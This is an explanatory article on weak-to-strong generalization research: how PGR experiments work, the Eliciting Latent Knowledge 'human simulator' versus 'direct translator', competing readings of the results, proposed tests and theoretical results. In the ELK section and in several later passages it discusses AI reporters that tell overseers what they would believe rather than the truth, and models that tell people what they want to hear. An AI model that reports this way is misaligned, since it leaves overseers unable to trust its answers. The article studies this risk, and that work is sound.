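# Tests that could show whether weak supervision will elicit superhuman knowledge

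## How weak-to-strong experiments work

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model, trained on the flawed answers of a less capable one, becomes more accurate than the model it learned from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) and devised the usual way to measure it. They were concerned that people may someday have to train AI systems that know more than any person does. People grading such a system would be in the same position as the weaker model in the experiment. If a large model can become more accurate than the small model that labeled its training data, a superhuman model might also become more accurate than the people who labeled its data. Researchers disagree about whether this inference is sound, and much of the disagreement concerns how the experiments work.

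Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, which teaches it the patterns in that text. Fine-tuning trains this base model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with answers. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of answers. The model produces outputs, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the scores can come from human raters or, in fields like mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the output is correct.

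Human rating may not keep working, because it depends on the rater being able to tell a good output from a bad one. Burns and colleagues imagine a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. The reviewer's labels would still carry information, but they would contain mistakes, concentrated on the questions where the model has most to add. Such a reviewer is a weak supervisor. Some researchers try to improve the labels, for instance by having models criticise one another's answers to help the rater. Weak-to-strong experiments instead use the flawed labels and measure how far a model trained on them can surpass them.

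### Three training runs

Testing this directly with human supervisors is difficult because nobody knows the correct answers to questions that are beyond every human. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system, and chose questions with known answers. Their models were base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest, so the gap between supervisor and student could be very wide.

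In one kind of task the researchers used, a model is given a science question and a proposed answer and must say whether the answer is right. Every item has a correct label, and the researchers balanced right and wrong answers so that guessing scores 50%. They split the items in half, keeping all items about the same question in the same half, and then trained three models.

1. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model that they fine-tuned on the correct labels in the first half. It then labelled the second half, errors included. These weak labels are probabilities ("70% likely to be right") and not bare verdicts.
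2. The strong student is a large pretrained model that they fine-tuned on the weak labels. It never sees a correct label.
3. The strong ceiling comes from the same large model, fine-tuned this time on correct labels. It serves as an estimate of what the large model can do when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

All three then take the same test, on fresh questions with correct labels. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, expresses the student's score as a fraction of the distance between the other two:

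PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the ceiling model 90% and the student 75%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling model scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0. The PGR was positive in nearly every setting Burns and colleagues tried, but it varied widely between tasks.

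*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) still uses this measure, but PGR has three limitations. It is a ratio, so a supervisor at 88%, a student at 89% and a ceiling at 90% also give 0.5, even though the student gains only one point. It is also a net figure. On a test of 100 questions, the student in the first example makes 15 fewer mistakes than its supervisor, but it might have corrected 20 of the supervisor's mistakes and added 5 of its own. Finally, computing PGR requires correct answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that there will be no such answers to train a ceiling on for tasks humans cannot evaluate, so PGR is unavailable in the situation the experiment is meant to represent.

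### Eliciting knowledge and teaching it

The hope behind the experiment rests on a distinction between two things that training can do. Elicitation gets a model to use knowledge or skill it already has. Teaching gives it something new. ("Knowledge" here is shorthand: the model's internal computation carries information that would yield the right answer, whether or not the model outputs that answer.)

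Training a base model to classify film reviews is an example of elicitation if its pretraining text included thousands of them. Asked to output 1 for a favourable review and 0 for a hostile one, the model may do badly at first, because a base model continues text and does not readily follow instructions. A few labelled reviews fix this by showing which task is wanted, since the model could already distinguish praise from complaint. Training a model on stock codes that a firm invented last week is an example of teaching. Nothing in pretraining links a brass hinge to the number 4471, so the training labels have to supply every pairing. If a label is wrong, the model learns the wrong code, because it has no other knowledge to check the label against.

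A weak supervisor cannot pass on an arbitrary fact that it does not have, but it may still be able to indicate which question it wants answered, even with a fair number of wrong labels, and leave the student to answer it. Burns and colleagues argue that this is enough for alignment. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, and that the supervisor's job is to draw that out.

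Knowledge is often only partly present in a pretrained model. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tracked a language model as it was fine-tuned on pairs of medical terms and their identifier codes. For some pairs, the pretrained model already had latent knowledge of the right code but did not reliably produce it as its top answer. This latent knowledge was the strongest predictor of how fast the model learned a pair.

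A test score taken before training will not show whether a capability is latent or absent. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the two can produce identical performance at the start, and both can improve with more data. They differ in how much information the labels have to supply. The paper's measure starts with how surprising each label is to the model, in bits. A label to which the model gave a 50% chance counts as one bit, and a label it was sure of counts as almost nothing. The excess description length is calculated by taking each training label's surprise just before the model trains on it, subtracting the average surprise of a new label once training has finished, and adding up the differences.

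Suppose a model starts by guessing on a yes-or-no task and ends up certain and correct. Its loss, summed over the training examples, is about 1 bit if it gets there after one example and about 500 bits if the loss falls steadily over a thousand. *Bits That Count* applies this measure to several model families and reports that elicitation sometimes needs only a single training example, while teaching a model to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap. So few parameters can hold very little new knowledge, so most of what appears must already have been in the model.

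*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues against classifying training by method, with fine-tuning counted as elicitation and reinforcement learning as discovery. Fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never have produced alone, and reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify what was already there.

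This complicates PGR, because the ceiling run is itself fine-tuning on correct labels. If that run teaches the large model something it didn't already know, the ceiling overstates how much there was to elicit. If the run fails to bring out everything the model knows, the ceiling is too low and PGR overstates how much of the gap the student recovered. In the example above, a true ceiling of 95% would lower the student's PGR from 0.5 to 0.43.

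### How a student can beat the labels it copies

It is surprising that the student improves on its supervisor at all, because training penalises it for every disagreement with the weak labels, even when the student is right. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, the student should learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. Something must therefore prevent perfect imitation in the experiments where the student improves.

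In the easiest case, the supervisor's errors follow no particular pattern. If it labels 80% of the reviews correctly, a student that follows the true rule, "is this reviewer pleased?", will match 80% of the labels. No other simple rule matches more. The student could match more only by memorising individual mistakes, and a short fine-tuning run on limited data gives it little opportunity to do that. It therefore learns the true rule and labels reviews more accurately than its supervisor.

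A student can outperform its teacher without being a more capable model. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for linear regression with a teacher and student of the same kind. The student outperforms the teacher when the number of teacher-labelled examples falls within a range that depends on the noise and the structure of the data. With too few examples, the student has too little signal to learn from, and with too many, it inherits the teacher's noise. A positive PGR therefore does not by itself prove that the student had hidden knowledge.

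In language models, though, a student's ability to surpass its weak supervisor seems to come largely from pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 154 snapshots of one model of about seven billion parameters, saved at successive points in its pretraining, and 317 snapshots of another. They trained each snapshot to judge which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a supervisor of about one billion parameters. Only students built from later snapshots beat the supervisor. The researchers froze the body of each network and trained only a simple readout on top of it, so whatever these students used to surpass their supervisor must already have been in the network before training on the weak labels. This is fairly direct support for the view that weak supervision elicits knowledge the student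 already has, though only on two closely related tasks.

Systematic errors are harder for the student to avoid learning. Suppose the supervisor always mistakes sarcasm for praise. A rule that judges whether the reviewer is pleased will match most of the labels, but a rule that predicts whether the supervisor would call the reviewer pleased will match all of them. More data and longer training favour the second rule. Whether the student learns it depends on how easily it can represent the supervisor's mistake.

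### The human simulator and the direct translator

The same two possibilities had appeared two years earlier in theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI system guards a diamond using many sensors and actuators. Part of the system, called the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any given sequence of actions, and the system carries out sequences whose forecast footage people would approve of. Some of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might replace the diamond with a convincing fake, and the footage would look fine. But if the predictor forecasts this footage correctly because it predicts that a fake will be on the pedestal, it must in some form contain the information that the diamond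 is gone.

To extract that information, the designers add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. At least two very different reporters would do well in this training.

The direct translator restates the predictor's internal representation of the situation in human terms. The predictor might track what is present at every point in space, while a person thinks in terms like "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag", so the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and names the place. The human simulator ignores most of this representation. It works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted footage and gives that as its answer.

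If a thief takes the diamond in full view of the camera, both reporters answer that it is gone. If the system has swapped the diamond for a fake, the direct translator still answers that it is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is on the pedestal, because a viewer would believe that. When all the training scenes are like the first, the two reporters get identical scores, and Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which one training would find. Any mistakes by the people labelling the scenes favour the simulator, which reproduces those mistakes and so fits the labels better.

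Harder training scenes rule out only some of the reporters that simulate a human viewer. A trusted person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in ways that fool the other viewers, and then label the footage truthfully. Training on this footage would penalize a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer thorough enough to check for every trick a human operator might think of. The second reporter would go wrong only on tampering that relies on something no human understands, and no human-made training set contains an example of that. Christiano and colleagues were looking for worst cases, and they argue that this failure is possible without estimating how likely it is.

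Their main argument sets labelling mistakes aside. Weak-to-strong experiments focus on these mistakes, and PGR helps distinguish a student that simulates its supervisor from one that reports its own best judgement. A perfect simulator would agree with its supervisor on every test question and have a PGR of 0, whereas a student that reported its own best judgement should have a PGR near 1. However, the experiments are an easier case than the vault. Burns and colleagues warn that their students had no special practice at imitating small language models, whereas a future system would have practice at imitating people (imitation salience). They also warn that the students may already have seen human answers to many of the test tasks in pretraining (pretraining leakage).

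## The two readings and what would tell them apart

Burns and colleagues found their results encouraging but gave two reasons why the results might not carry over to superhuman models. Their hope and doubts lead to opposite readings of the same experiments. On the optimistic reading, a student beats its supervisor because it already knows the answers, and a superhuman model will know far more, so people will have more to draw out. On the pessimistic reading, the student does well because people had already written the answers down, so the method will stop working on questions people haven't answered.

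### The optimistic reading

The optimists' premise is that a model able to do a task should also represent whether it did the task well, so weak labels only have to pick out a concept it already has. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) share this premise in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They argue that pretrained models already have rich representations of truthfulness, helpfulness and mathematical correctness, so later training should not need to teach much about them. Their method, internal coherence maximization, uses no outside labels and instead fine-tunes a model on labels it generated itself.

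A rough calculation shows how unreliable labels can still identify the right concept. Suppose a pretrained model has a thousand concepts that a supervisor's yes-or-no labels might plausibly be about. Picking one out of a thousand takes about 10 bits of information. A label that is right 70% of the time, with errors scattered at random, carries about 0.12 bits. In the best case, roughly 85 such labels would identify the concept, compared with 10 perfect ones.

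People have to understand the question, but they don't have to know the answer. Christiano and colleagues, whose work gives the pessimists their strongest argument, agree. In their example, people can easily ask whether a diamond is still in its vault, however hard the theft was to follow.

Burns and colleagues also suggest signs of success that people could look for without correct labels. A student that has found the intended concept should disagree with the supervisor where the supervisor is wrong. Its answers should be logically consistent with one another and remain consistent when a question is reworded. If the concept was already prominent in the model, training should bring it out without changing the model much.

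Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, had described a similar hope in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). He imagines an AI system that makes money for its owner and also answers questions, with its answers trained only on questions that people can reliably answer. If the system buys a stock because it expects a merger, the owner would like it to mention the merger. Training might produce this behavior because honestly reporting its beliefs could be a simple and natural rule for the system to learn. After seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists were counting on something like this. *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) has since offered a mathematical proof that weak feedback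 can elicit latent knowledge from a pretrained model.

The optimists do not claim that the superhuman case is settled. Jan Leike, who co-authored the papers by Burns and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that he had never been more optimistic about alignment, and that simple interventions had worked well on the models of the time. But he called this alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced, and he described the superhuman case as unsolved. He plans to put that case off by having people build a model about as good as they are at alignment research, check its work, and let it tackle the harder problem. This plan relies on weak supervision for much less than it could do if the optimistic reading were right.

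### The pessimistic reading

The calculation above assumed that the supervisor's errors were scattered at random. If one of the model's thousand concepts is "what this supervisor would say", it fits every label, and more labels only add evidence for it. A model with long practice at predicting people would probably have that concept already, which is the worry about imitation salience. The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments had no such practice at predicting small models. The larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and the researchers warn that this may have inflated their results.

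Christiano adds that if a system already has to predict people as part of its work, it can reuse that machinery to answer questions the way a person would. To answer honestly, it may need new machinery to translate its own representation of the world into human language. The further that representation is from human ways of thinking, the more machinery the translation is likely to need.

A separate worry is pretraining leakage, in which the student was already trained on people's correct answers. One of the tasks Burns and colleagues used consists of simple science questions, and they think it highly likely that the pretraining text contained similar ones. Other tasks may have appeared in online forums or in slightly different wording. In such cases, the weak labels only have to elicit answers the student has already learned. Much of what a superhuman model knows would have no human source,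 because the model might have learned it through reinforcement learning or from patterns in its data that nobody has put into words. Burns and colleagues expect such knowledge to be harder to elicit.

They also report one result that counts against leakage as the whole explanation. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise image models pretrained with DINO, a method that uses no labels. The students had seen no classification labels during pretraining, yet they did significantly better than AlexNet. So a student can surpass its supervisor without having seen anyone do the task. But these models also had no particular practice at predicting AlexNet's mistakes, so the experiment doesn't ease the worry about imitation salience.

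The worst-case argument from the vault is harder to answer, because a human simulator fits even labels that contain no mistakes. Christiano and colleagues consider making the human labelers better informed by giving them AI assistants that speed up science. They assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and capable. People could then label much harder cases correctly. But a reporter that simulates these better-informed people would fit the new labels just as well, and it would still go wrong wherever the AI system understood something that these people did not. Christiano and colleagues think such gaps are plausible. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold might take far fewer resources than training one that can explain why they fold that way.

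Another response is to reward reporters in training when their answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because a direct translator draws on that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a bad reporter could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the footage. Its answers would vary with the state but reveal nothing about the diamond.

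Christiano and colleagues concentrate on worst cases because a method that works at human level might break down soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and little time to replace it. They also say it would help to have correct labels for scenes that human viewers would misjudge. An experiment meant to decide between the two readings needs such labels too.

### What each reading predicts

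The two readings predict the same result for many experiments. The table gives their predictions for a student that can work out the right answers.

| Test | Optimistic reading | Pessimistic reading |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's errors are scattered slips | The student corrects many of them | The student corrects many of them |
| The supervisor shares a common misconception, and the right answer is widely published | The student corrects it | Unclear: the right answer is easy to elicit, but the misconception is easy to copy |
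| The supervisor shares a common misconception, and nobody has published the right answer | The student corrects it | The student repeats it |
| The same people supervise larger and larger students | Gains hold up or grow | Gains shrink as the students get better at predicting their supervisors |

A result helps to decide between the readings only if one of them made that result more likely than the other did. In terms of odds:

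odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result on the optimistic reading / probability on the pessimistic reading)

Suppose a student corrects half of its supervisor's slips, and this result had a 90% chance under both readings. The likelihood ratio is 1, so nobody should change their mind. Now suppose the student corrects half of a set of misconceptions that nobody had corrected in print. If this result had a 60% chance under the optimistic reading and a 10% chance under the pessimistic one, the ratio is 6. Someone who began at even odds should now be about 86% confident in the optimistic reading.

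Christiano proposed an experiment of this kind in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). It starts with a model that has read a lot of English and French but few translations. The experimenters train it to answer English questions about French grammar and the meanings of French words, then ask it about something they left out of training, such as whether the writer of a passage is angry or sad. The model must have some grasp of tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word, and bilingual people can judge its answers. Christiano thought success should eventually make pessimists less worried, while fluent but false answers would seriously challenge the most optimistic views.

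Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. A sceptic in the comments on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* put the chance of a negative result at more than 80%. If the two agreed on what counted as success, a success would favour Christiano's view by at least 2.5 to 1, and a failure would favour the sceptic's by at least 1.6 to 1. Those ratios are modest, and the sceptic said the forecast depended considerably on the definition of success.

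The two also disagreed about consistency, one of the signs of success that Burns and colleagues later proposed. Christiano thought that enough checks for plausible and coherent answers would rule out nearly every way of answering except the truth and some very good bluffs, so training might well produce truthful answers. The sceptic replied that a model's answers could fall anywhere between completely honest and coherent but often wrong, and that coherence checks would not determine where.

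A failure in this experiment would be hard to interpret. Christiano expected models to eventually start telling people what they want to hear, but he did not expect this of a model like GPT-3. If such a model answered badly, the more likely cause would be a more ordinary failure to apply what it had learned to a new kind of question. He said optimists could not reply that a more capable model would do better, because the experiment uses a subject the model already understands. He also agreed with the sceptic that a failure would not undermine a different hope, that AI systems can help people supervise hard questions by summarising arguments and breaking problems into parts that people can check.

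### Two students with the same score

Performance gap recovered (PGR), which Leike cites as the measure that makes progress on weak-to-strong generalization visible, can hide the difference that matters here. Two students can have the same PGR for very different reasons.

Suppose a supervisor answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 700 right. Of its 300 errors, 150 are careless mistakes and 150 are misconceptions it shares with most people. The ceiling model gets the same 700 right and corrects 75 errors of each kind. Students P and Q, both trained on the supervisor's labels, also get those 700 right.

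| | Slips corrected (of 150) | Misconceptions corrected (of 150) | Total right | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0 | 0 | 700 | 0 |
| Student P | 75 | 0 | 775 | 0.5 |
| Student Q | 37 | 38 | 775 | 0.5 |
| Ceiling | 75 | 75 | 850 | 1 |

Each student recovers 75 of the 150 points between the supervisor and the ceiling. On the misconceptions alone, P recovers none of the 75 points available and Q recovers 38, or about half.

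Burns and colleagues also measure how often a student gives the same answer as its supervisor, but that would not distinguish P from Q either. Each student agrees with the supervisor on 925 questions and disagrees on 75. Even among the 300 questions that the supervisor got wrong, each student agrees with it on 225. The experimenters would see a difference only if they sorted the errors by kind.

P behaves like its supervisor without the careless slips. People could get much the same improvement without a strong model, by answering each question several times and taking the majority answer. If a person slips on 15% of questions, independently each time, the majority of five attempts will be wrong through carelessness on fewer than 3%. But no number of attempts will remove a misconception. Experimenters can therefore sort the errors by putting each question to a supervisor several times, or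 to several people separately, and treating the errors that keep coming back as misconceptions and the rest as slips.

Sorting the errors is not enough to decide between the readings. Q's pretraining text may have contained the answers to the 38 misconceptions it corrected. P may have corrected none because it had not learned the right answers. The ceiling model did correct 75, but it may have learned some of those answers from its training on correct labels.

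### Five conditions for a good test

A good test has to rule out these other explanations in advance. It should meet five conditions.

1. The correct answer does not depend on human judgement. Wen and colleagues tested one of their models on which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless, and took the majority vote of four people as the correct answer. A model that perfectly predicted how the majority would vote would score 100% on that test, so the score cannot distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator. The problem gets worse as models improve. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, argue that existing metrics cannot reflect the quality of text from models that outperform people. A good test needs a resolution, meaning a later event, a measurement or a proof that fixes the answer whatever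 people think of it.

2. The test includes questions that people get wrong, and the experimenters know which ones they are. Only these questions can tell a simulator from a translator, and they need a score of their own, because an overall score can hide them, as it does with P and Q.

3. Separate evidence shows that the strong model has the capability. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure of elicitation only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows that it is wrong. The best evidence of knowledge is something else the model does that depends on it. A model that continues an angry French letter in an angry tone has registered the anger, whatever it says when someone asks about it.

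4. Training uses only weak labels. This applies to the experimenters' choices as well as to the data. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that they could raise PGR by 15 percentage points by stopping training at the moment when the student did best on the correct labels. They called this cheating and did not count it as a valid method. They also checked their methods against correct labels many times while developing them, although they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

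5. The answers are absent from the training text, in any wording. Huang and colleagues warn that fixed benchmarks leak into training data and make later models look better than they are. Wen and colleagues could not check for this directly in their experiments with Llama models, because they had no access to the pretraining text. Leakage can also come in later. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues gave their models extra training on chatbot replies, without the human ratings, and noted that people or stronger models might have written some of those replies. The surest protection is a date. If nobody knew the answer until after developers had finished collecting the training text, the model cannot have read it there.

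Meeting all five at once is hard. Experimenters usually know that a belief is mistaken because someone has published a correction, which may then also be in the training text. Two proposals from the researchers themselves show this difficulty.

Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children supervise today's strongest models. The experimenters could easily find the children's mistakes and show that the model knows better. The supervisors would also be human, which would make this a fairer test of imitation salience. But adults have written down the correct answers to nearly everything the children get wrong, so those answers would appear throughout the training text.

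Christiano suggests using a model that plays a game such as Go and also speaks English. Experimenters would train it to answer some kinds of question about the game and test it on others. The rules determine whether a group of stones can survive, and the model's play shows what it understands. In a version with StarCraft, a strategy video game, he proposes leaving all writing about the game out of pretraining, which would deal with leakage. But the model would then know little about people's mistaken beliefs about the game, so it would have few human mistakes to copy. Experimenters might do better to keep weak players' writing and remove strong players' writing. The model would then know the common mistakes, and it could have learned the right answers only by playing.

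## What theory says about when a student surpasses its supervisor

Researchers have tried to predict mathematically when a student will correct its supervisor's mistakes and when it will copy them. Their proofs cover models much simpler than a language model, but they show exactly which assumptions correcting those mistakes depends on.

### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks with numerical answers, such as predicting how soluble a molecule is. They measure error as the average squared difference between a prediction and the truth. In the simplest version, the student keeps its pretrained network fixed and trains only a final layer, which adds up the network's features with different weights. After training, the student still disagrees with some of the supervisor's labels. The average squared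 disagreement is the misfit, and they prove that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

All of the student's disagreement with its supervisor therefore counts as improvement. The proof requires that the functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that a blend of any two of them is also in the set. It also requires that the set contain the true function and that training find the function in the set that best fits the weak labels.

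The reason is geometric. Each possible way of answering the questions can be treated as a point in space, where the squared distance between two points is their average squared disagreement. The functions the student can learn form a flat floor, with the truth on the floor and the supervisor above it. Training moves the student to the point on the floor directly below the supervisor, which is the closest it can get. The line from the student to the supervisor is at a right angle to the line from the student to the truth, so by Pythagoras' theorem the supervisor's error equals the misfit plus the student's error. If the functions the student can learn form a convex set with edges, the angle can be wider than a right angle, and then the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by more than the misfit.

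*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a linear student able to express the truth improves on its supervisor by exactly the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent, and inherits the rest. Suppose a supervisor grades essays with an error of 0.10. Of this, 0.04 comes from overrating long essays, and the student has a feature that tracks length. The other 0.06 comes from quirks that no combination of the student's features can reproduce. The student learns the preference for length but not the quirks, so its error is 0.04.

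Charikar and colleagues checked the inequality by having small networks supervise a larger one on physical properties of molecules, and the gains were close to the misfit. In simulations where the network with the better features was the supervisor, the misfit instead matched the accuracy the student lost. The same happened when they gave both networks very little pretraining data, because the larger student ended up with worse features than its smaller supervisor. Disagreement is therefore a good sign only when the student's features suit the task better than the supervisor's.

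The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the student can express the truth. If the student's best available function misses the truth by a small error ε, the guarantee weakens by an amount of order √ε. For an ε of 0.01 that is about 0.1, as much as the essay grader's entire error. Li and Cai construct two situations that experimenters could not tell apart without correct labels, however many unlabelled questions they had. The supervisor gives the same answers in both, and the student disagrees with it by 1 in both. In one situation the student's error is 3 lower than the supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher.

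Language models also usually train with a different measure of error, cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the label. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to this measure, but its training method swaps the roles of student and label in the objective and averages many final layers, so the result is not a guarantee about ordinary fine-tuning.

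### Which errors the student keeps

A widespread human misconception resembles the preference for long essays. A model pretrained on human text has seen the misconception many times and probably has features that track it, so it can fit labels that contain it. But it has no feature that predicts when a tired person will tick the wrong box. On this account, we would expect a student like P from the previous section, which corrected its supervisor's slips but none of the misconceptions.

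The supervisor's accuracy is not enough to predict how much error the student will inherit. Li and Cai give an example of two cases in which the supervisors' average error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the largest part of the supervisors' error.

The inequality also implies that if a student can already express the truth, making it larger should shrink its gain, because extra features can only help it fit more of its supervisor's mistakes. This is what pessimists predict, but Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer mistakes. One possible explanation is that a student doesn't copy every error it can represent. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) proves under fairly general conditions that a student copies only the errors that line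 up with its principal representations, roughly the strongest and most reliable patterns in its features. This holds even if the student fits every wrong label in its training set.

Xue and colleagues turned this into a measure that needs no correct labels. It estimates how much the student's principal representations cover that the supervisor's do not, because supervisor errors there are the ones that hold the student back. The measure tracked student performance on five language tasks involving 52 language models. But it requires access to the supervisor's internal representations, which researchers can read from a small model but not from a person.

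The length of training also matters. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a small neural network that, when data is plentiful, corrects its supervisor's labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long on weak labels. Stopping early could protect a student from its supervisor's misconceptions, but it is hard to know when to stop without correct answers to check against.

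### Labels as evidence about a concept

Somerstep and colleagues are more pessimistic about fine-tuning and more optimistic about elicitation. They treat a pretrained model as a mixture of latent concepts, each a different way of answering, with a weight for how readily the model uses it. In their setup, the supervisor uses the right concept but carries it out badly. Their running example of a concept is talking like a pirate. They told a small model, Falcon 7B, to answer as a pirate and asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. It answered in pirate style but incorrectly named John Wayne.

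Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the student the supervisor's mistakes along with the style. Somerstep and colleagues prove this for a student that is trained on the weak labels with a penalty of strength η for departing from its original behaviour. With no penalty, the student inherits all of the supervisor's squared bias. With η equal to 1, its error is at least a quarter of the supervisor's squared bias plus a quarter of the original model's. A stronger penalty removes more of the supervisor's errors but also more of the concept the labels were meant to teach.

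This is consistent with the misfit result. In this model the student can represent the supervisor's biased answers perfectly, so the misfit is zero and the inequality does not guarantee any gain.

Their alternative, refinement, uses the weak labels as clues to which concept is wanted. The experimenters prompt the strong model with several weakly labelled examples followed by a new question, then fine-tune it on its own answers. When GPT-3.5 was shown pirate-style examples and asked about Billy the Kid, it replied as a pirate and correctly named Paul Newman, using facts it already knew.

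One paper proves that the error from picking the wrong concept shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. The rate depends on the square of the overlap between the supervisor's version of the concept and the true one, so halving the overlap roughly quadruples the number of examples the model needs. In the paper's tests, which GPT-4o graded, GPT-4o-mini scored 7.3 out of 10 for content on a set of factual questions after refinement with labels from Llama 2. It scored 3.8 when the weak labels were passed through an intermediate model instead. On mathematics problems, refinement improved GPT-3.5 but did little for GPT-4o-mini.

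Two of the proof's assumptions are doubtful for superhuman questions. The first is that the right concept is already in the mixture, and the number of examples needed grows without limit as that concept's weight approaches zero. The second is that the weak labels resemble none of the other concepts. This rules out a mixture that contains the human simulator, because a concept of "what this supervisor would say" would resemble the labels more closely than the right concept does.

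In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) reach a compatible result in another simplified setting. Their student learns a task's easy features from its teacher and relies on its own broader pretraining for hard features that the teacher cannot capture. Here too, the pretraining must already have supplied those hard features.

### Improvement through coherence

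If the useful knowledge comes from the strong model, the supervisor may be unnecessary. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of methods that work without one, including the internal coherence maximization of Wen and colleagues. Coherence here is the log probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers taken together.

They illustrate it with two questions about which sauces someone has on burgers and fries. A model gives mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries a 35% chance each, so both beat mayonnaise when the questions are answered separately. But it gives that combination only a 17.5% chance, compared with 30% for mayonnaise on both, so mayonnaise on both is the more coherent pair of answers. To find coherent answers to thousands of questions, their algorithm repeatedly picks one question and answers it again in light of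 the current answers to all the others. In early tests, this raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics.

A set of answers is coherent if the pretrained model can describe it in few bits, and the guarantees depend on how many bits the correct answers take. One bound starts with a set of correctly labelled examples. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the full set of correct answers takes 10 bits to describe, as it would if the truth were one of about a thousand equally likely patterns. If the method balances fit to the labels against coherence as the theorem specifies, it will be at least 77% accurate with 95% confidence. If the correct answers take 250 bits, the lower bound on accuracy falls below zero, so it provides no guarantee.

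Qiu and colleagues also prove that the best starting point, in a limited sense, is the model that most closely approximates whatever produced the correct answers, which in practice means a pretrained model. The theorem shows only that this choice maximises a lower bound on accuracy in bad cases, and they caution that another method could do better in typical ones. They offer only a conjecture, with a heuristic argument, for why maximising coherence should work without an explicit term for accuracy on labelled examples.

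Qiu and colleagues consider whether the method could settle on answers that are coherent but false, as in a conspiracy theory. They argue that pretraining has already exposed the model to so much evidence that most such answers are improbable, but they leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. They also acknowledge that the accuracy guarantee can fail completely on questions unrelated to the training data. Where people share a mistake and have written many mutually consistent texts about it, the mistake may well take fewer bits to encode than the truth.

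A more hopeful possibility is that a model could reach conclusions nobody had written down by searching all of human writing for inconsistencies. Qiu and colleagues point out that special relativity came from an inconsistency between the fixed speed of light and the behaviour of fast-moving objects. The text would already have to contain the pieces of those conclusions.

### The labeller as a hypothesis

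Somerstep and colleagues assume that the strong model treats the weak labels as correct. A 2025 LessWrong post, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, questions whether a strong enough model would do so. Viewed as a Bayesian reasoner, such a model assigns probabilities to many hypotheses about where its data came from, including that a weak labeller produced it. Given enough labels, that hypothesis should become the most probable, and the model should predict the labeller's answers.

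This could happen quickly. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, in a pattern that the strong model can recognise. Under the hypothesis that the labels are the truth plus random mistakes, each label carries about 0.72 bits of surprise on average. Under a hypothesis that predicts each label with 99% confidence, it carries about 0.01 bits. The second hypothesis gains about 0.7 bits per label, so even if it started out a million times less likely, it would become as likely as the first after fewer than 30 labels.

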